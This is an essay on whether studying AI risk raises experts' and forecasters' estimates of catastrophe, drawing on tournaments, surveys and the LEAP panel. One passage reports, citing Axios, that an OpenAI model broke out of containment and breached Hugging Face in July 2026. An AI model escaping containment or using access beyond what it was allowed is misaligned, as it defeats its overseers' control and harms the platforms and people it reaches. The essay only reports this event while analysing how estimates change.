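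The dropout rate was 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters. Some of the experts who left may have been the ones best able to persuade the superforecasters, or they may have been the least worried, in which case the experts' final median would be higher than the median of all the experts who signed up. One commenter suggested that experts who agree to spend months debating the end of the world with strangers are unusually open to strange ideas, which may also make them more receptive to arguments for AI catastrophe. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Pay weakened selection far more among superforecasters than among experts.

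The 2023 project fixed many of these problems, with moderators, video calls, assigned reading and well-informed opponents, and the sceptics' estimates still hardly changed. Thin engagement is therefore a good but insufficient explanation of why the 2022 tournament failed to change minds. Defenders of the learning explanation can reply that the project was still short, since eighty hours over two months is only two weeks of full-time work. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an argument deeply may take longer than learning to summarize it. This may be true, but if learning explains the difference, most of the change should come early. An effect that appears only after years of study is also harder to separate from the effect of spending those years among people who already believe the risk is serious.

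The sceptics may also have been anchored, meaning that their initial estimates kept their later ones close. Rosenberg and colleagues describe them as somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Since neither group moved far, anchoring could explain the concerned group's persistence just as well as the sceptics'.

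The wording of a question can also anchor people. In a survey that accompanied the tournament, college graduates gave estimates nearly a million times lower when they saw odds instead of percentages. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the same would happen to experts. One of the institute's employees, speaking for himself, thought the effect would be smaller, because most experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter replied that even a much smaller effect could matter. If asking for odds lowered experts' answers by a factor of 1,000, a 3% estimate would become 0.003%.

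Very small estimates may therefore be less informative than they seem. The sceptics' first estimates in the 2023 project ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, so the highest was 30 million times the lowest (although one of the low numbers may have been the typo). People who agree that something is "extremely unlikely" can give very different numbers for it. A change from 0.10% to 0.12% is tiny compared with this spread, and the medians might not show it if the sceptics had become noticeably more uneasy but didn't know how to put that in numbers.

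Together, the two projects are evidence against the strong form of the learning explanation, in which the arguments persuade most careful people who work through them. They don't show that worried specialists are wrong, or that none of the specialists learned anything. A better test would be to pick forecasters at random, before anyone had asked for their views on AI, and pay half of them to study the arguments on both sides for several months while the other half studied something else.

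### Who forecast AI progress better?

If the worried specialists know something that superforecasters don't, they might also make better predictions about AI. The institute's first, weak evidence suggested the opposite. In the 2022 tournament, the people who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI risk. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The top fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, gave a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. The institute and Hadshar also point out that superforecasters did well on this measure mainly because they were better at predicting one another. They are a small group who have often discussed forecasts together, so this may only show that they know one another's opinions.

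The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about how well AI systems would do on tests. Three of these used MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts). The fourth was when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. An AI did so in July 2025.

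| What happened | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts had given these outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Their median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, while the experts' was 2030.

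Multiplying the four ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1, but that would treat the questions as independent. The four results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because all the questions depend on how fast AI improved in general, and someone who guessed that correctly would do well on all of them.

The results on other subjects do not show that experts forecast more accurately either. The institute's summary of the scoring, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, reports that both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did, and that the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million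 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and hydrogen, and they were right about AI but wrong about hydrogen. Specialists may generally be optimistic about how quickly their own field will change, and that optimism may have happened to be correct for AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

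The institute did not compare participants by how long they had studied AI risk, and an expert on AI isn't necessarily an expert on its dangers. Some outside evidence suggests that good forecasters can be more worried than the superforecasters were. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that estimates of AI risk from Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, and the forecasting site Metaculus were higher than the average superforecaster's. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* guessed that Samotsvety's few members had spent longer thinking about the subject. The first commenter also acknowledged the influence of the community they belong to, so it is unclear whether study or the people around them raised their estimates.

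### Why short-run accuracy is weak evidence about extinction

Participants' forecasting accuracy so far gives little reason to trust one group over another on AI risk. The institute divided participants into four accuracy bands based on the resolved questions and compared their estimates of long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and the most accurate forecasters were about as worried about AI as the least accurate.

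One reason may be that the questions couldn't show which side was right about 2100. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least concerned about AI largely agreed on 45 shorter-run indicators, and the outcome of a 2024 question can't distinguish between people who gave the same forecast.

The groups did disagree about benchmarks, but the benchmark results have little bearing on their main disagreement. The sceptics in the 2023 project already expected AI to surpass people at most work by 2100, and they would give almost the same estimate of catastrophe whether or not AI solved novel mathematical problems by 2030. A superforecaster who badly underestimated AI at mathematics could therefore consistently leave her extinction estimate almost unchanged. She has more reason to raise it if she had been counting on AGI to arrive late. But in the survey after the tournament, superforecasters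 who assume AGI by 2070 still give a median of only 1%, so fast progress alone would not bring them up to the experts' estimates.

Superforecasters' records are also short. Most of the evidence for their skill comes from questions about politics that resolved within two years, and a person can be very good at those but unable to tell a one-in-a-thousand danger from a one-in-ten danger over 80 years. Researchers would need many comparable events to test that ability directly, and human extinction from AI has no precedent.

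Waiting would not help much either. The median sceptic in the 2023 project gave humanity a 99.88% chance of reaching 2100 without an AI catastrophe, and the median concerned participant gave it an 80% chance. If humanity got there without one, the likelihood ratio in the sceptics' favor would be about 1.25, smaller than the ratio in the earlier example for a single good argument from a one-sided book.

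## The same people's estimates over several years

The paid forecasters worked on AI risk for weeks or months. Few researchers have collected the repeated answers from the same people needed to tell whether a person's estimate keeps rising over years of study. The 2022 tournament took forecasts from the same people for months, but it stopped at the end of October 2022.

### Asking the 2016 respondents again

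Researchers have followed up at least twice with the people who took the 2016 AI Impacts survey. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote to all 352 of them in 2019. They received 84 replies and could match 49 people to usable forecasts from both years. In 2016, those 49 as a group gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062. In 2019, they gave the same chance by 2076, but a shift of that size in such a small group could easily be chance.

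Those forecasts are about when advanced AI will arrive, not whether it will be dangerous. The survey also repeated the 2016 question about long-run outcomes, including an "extremely bad" one. Comparing each person's two answers would have shown whether they had become more worried, but Zhang and colleagues reported only a joint result for returning and new respondents. The median for "extremely bad" among all 373 people was 2%, and the mean was 7%. The returning respondents were about as optimistic overall as the new ones, but this doesn't show whether any of them had changed their minds.

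In 2022, AI Impacts again contacted people from the 2016 and 2019 surveys, and this matched panel could have filled the gap. AI Impacts describes the panel's design in its account of the 2022 survey but gives no results from it, and no comparison of the same people's catastrophe answers seems to have been published since. Such a comparison could use only the question about five long-run outcomes, because the questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment were new in 2022.

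The panel's answers would help explain a change between the two main surveys. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2022, but the mean rose from 9% to 14%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 50% chance rose from 3% to 9%. Some researchers may have become very worried, or very worried people may have entered the field. The surveys don't show which happened because they mostly reached different people.

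One problem with a panel is that the people who reply a second time may differ from those who don't. In 2019, 14% of the returning respondents had undergraduate degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't return. Respondents with Asian degrees gave higher extinction estimates in the 2023 survey, so a panel that loses them may look less worried than the original group.

People's answers also vary when their views haven't changed. PPC Land's *Harvard finds better surveys still cannot cut 23% flip rate* describes a study that asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with a few unrelated questions in between. About 23% of the answers changed. Waiting longer before asking again doesn't solve this. *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability* explains that people are less likely to remember their first answer after a long gap, but more likely to have learned something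 that changes how they understand the question.

A small panel would have trouble detecting a gradual rise through this noise. Suppose each person's answer about catastrophe typically changes by 15 percentage points at random from one round to the next. The average change among 49 people would then have a standard error of about 2 points (15 divided by the square root of 49), so a real rise of less than about 4 points would be hard to tell from chance. Detecting a one-point rise would take at least 900 people.

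### A continuing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project. The first round took place in the summer of 2025.

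In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, answering separately for two scenarios. In the "slow" scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the "rapid" one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers.

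| AI catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This is one round of answers, so it can't show whether anyone's estimate has risen. Both figures for 2100 are below the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament for a catastrophe of the same size. This isn't evidence that experts have become less worried, because the two groups are different and the 2022 experts didn't have to assume a particular speed of progress.

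Someone's overall estimate could rise because they come to see the rapid scenario as more likely, even if they think each scenario is as dangerous as before. A panelist who accepts the median figures for 2100 and gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance and the slow one 80% has an overall estimate of 3.6%. If a year of impressive new models persuades her that the two scenarios are equally likely, her estimate rises to 6%.

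LEAP asked its panelists in the summer of 2025, and again about nine months later, how likely AI was to reach each level of the Technological Richter Scale by 2040. On this scale, which the writer Nate Silver devised to rate the size of a technology's effects, credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times.

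| Group | Average expected level, 2025 | Average expected level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their estimates about twice as much as experts did, which roughly halved the gap between the two groups. They may have had more to learn about AI, which would fit the learning explanation, or they may have been correcting forecasts that events had already shown to be too low. The public's estimates hardly changed over the same nine months, so news may mostly affect people who follow it closely.

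About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% ended more than one level higher and 11% more than one level lower. The question doesn't measure worry, since someone can think AI will matter as much as agriculture because they expect it to cure diseases. In the same 2026 round, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

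### Years of study, year of entry and calendar year

If LEAP repeated its catastrophe question every year and everyone's estimate rose, that wouldn't show that study caused the rise, because someone who has studied AI risk for another year has also lived through another year of AI news. Comparing people who took up the subject at different times doesn't solve this, because a person's years of study equal the calendar year minus the year they started, so any two of these numbers determine the third. Demographers have the same problem with age, date and year of birth.

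The table shows an invented panel of three groups that began studying AI risk at different times, and gives each group's average estimate in three different years.

| Began studying in | Asked in 2022 | Asked in 2024 | Asked in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| 2020 | 7% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022 | 5% | 7% | 9% |

The numbers fit two interpretations equally well. The more obvious one is that everyone starts at 5% and adds one point for each year of study. The other is that study has no effect. Instead, events in the news raise everyone's estimate by one point each calendar year, and each year's newcomers would give an estimate one point lower than the previous year's newcomers if researchers asked both on the same day. People who began in 2022 would have said 1% in 2018, but four years of news brought them to 5% by the time they started, the same estimate the 2018 newcomers gave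 when they started.

Both interpretations give the same nine numbers. They would also give the same numbers for every other starting date and survey year, so a larger or longer panel wouldn't help distinguish between them.

The algebra shows why. Suppose a person's estimate is

a + b × (years of study) + c × (calendar year) + d × (year of entry).

Years of study equal the calendar year minus the year of entry, so this is the same as

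a + (b + c) × (calendar year) + (d − b) × (year of entry).

The answers determine only b + c and d − b, which are 1 and −1 in the table. In the first interpretation, b = 1 and the others are zero, while in the second, b = 0, c = 1 and d = −1. A third possibility is b = 3, c = −2 and d = 2. Study would then raise estimates by three points a year, events would lower everyone's estimates by two points a year, and each year's newcomers would be two points more worried than the last.

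The second interpretation is also plausible. In 2015 AI risk was an obscure subject, and few people would have sought it out without some worry. By 2025 a student could come across it in the news or on a university course. Later newcomers may therefore be less prone to worry than earlier ones.

Sudden changes are easier to interpret than steady trends. Events are the likely cause if nearly everyone's estimate jumps in the same few months, however long they have studied AI risk. Study is the better explanation if each group's estimate rises steeply in its first year of study and then levels off, whenever the group started, because a steady flow of news would not produce that pattern.

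Researchers could also follow people who don't study AI risk. If estimates rise by four percentage points over two years among people who study it and by three among those who don't, studying can explain only about one point of the rise, assuming both groups would otherwise have reacted to the news in the same way. That assumption is doubtful when people choose whether to study.

### Why the years since 2023 are hard to interpret

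In the AI Impacts surveys, the year by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060. According to Grace and colleagues, it then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The mean probability researchers gave to an "extremely bad" outcome fell over that year, so changes in expected timing don't reliably bring changes in worry.

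The most recent events were more alarming. Axios says that in about a year AI made large leaps in autonomy, cyber capability and the ability to speed up AI research. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Specialists and newspaper readers learned about the breach at the same time.

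Suppose a researcher put the probability of AI catastrophe at 5% when she began studying AI risk in 2023 and now puts it at 15%. In those three years she has also seen new models and a serious security breach, and she might have reached 15% even if she had studied another subject. We can't tell from her estimates how much of the ten-point rise came from studying AI risk.

Study and events may also combine to change an estimate. A person who knows the argument for instrumental convergence may see an AI breaking out of a test environment as early evidence for it, while someone who doesn't know the argument may see an ordinary security failure. If the first person's estimate rose by ten points and the second's didn't change, it would make little sense to divide the ten points between study and the news, because neither would have had this effect alone.

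LEAP's catastrophe question closed on June 10, before the July breach, so the institute could measure the breach's effect by asking the same people again. It would also need to record how much each person had read about AI risk in the meantime, and preferably randomly assign some panelists to read about it.

### Public changes of mind

Some well-known researchers have publicly changed their position and explained why. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. He changed his mind mainly because the latest language models had impressed him and he had come to think that digital systems might learn better than brains do, since many copies of a model can share what each has learned.

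In December 2024, Hinton told the BBC that there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years, having earlier said 10%. In September 2026, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he told the BBC that a 10% risk "seems a not unreasonable estimate". We can't tell whether his estimate rose or fell, because we don't know which period he had in mind in 2026. Over 30 years, 10% would be a stable or slightly lower estimate. But he was responding to a debat that Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next ten years had set off, and 10% within ten years is a higher risk per year than 20% within 30.

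Yoshua Bengio had encountered the main arguments for AI risk by 2019, when he discussed instrumental convergence online with Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell. He began warning prominently about catastrophe only in 2023, apparently because ChatGPT had convinced him that human-level AI could arrive much sooner than he had thought.

Bengio later moved the other way. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year, because he believed his research had found a technical solution to the biggest risks, which is to build AI systems that make honest predictions but have no goals of their own. He had been working on AI safety for several years by then, so he became less worried with further study. He did not give a new probability.

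Three of the concerned participants in the 2023 forecasting project had also lowered their estimates because of the public and political reaction to GPT-4.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, has studied AI risk for about a decade. According to Semafor, he has long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. In September 2026 he warned of a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Axios reports that he was concerned about AI entering a rapid cycle of self-improvement, which is a concern about AI's capabilities.

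It is less clear that Christiano's probability had risen. He already saw a meaningful risk in 2023, when he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% in a LessWrong post, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. His 2026 statement gave no number. The clearest change is in the timing, and he may expect the danger sooner without thinking it more likely overall.

Joe Carlsmith's increase from 5% to more than 10% is the clearest case of a person changing his estimate because of an argument, in this case his own. Hinton, Bengio and Christiano mostly attributed their changes to what AI systems could do or would soon be able to do. That still counts as learning if the evidence justified the change. But they had this evidence because AI had advanced, not because they had read for another year, so their cases are weak evidence about whether more study alone raises estimates.

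Cases like these also reach the public selectively. Journalists are more likely to report that a Turing Award winner has become afraid of his own invention than that he gives the same estimate as last year. Suppose that over three years 50 researchers raise their estimates sharply, 50 lower them sharply and 900 don't change theirs. If journalists report 20 of the rises and two of the falls, their readers will see ten times as many researchers become more worried as less worried, although the two groups are the same size.

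These people had often changed jobs or colleagues at about the time their views changed. Hinton spoke out as he left Google, Christiano issued his warning as he joined OpenAI's board and safety committee, and Bengio became more optimistic because of a solution his own nonprofit is developing. Their reasons may be entirely sincere, but an outsider can't tell how much of each change came from the evidence and how much from the new position.
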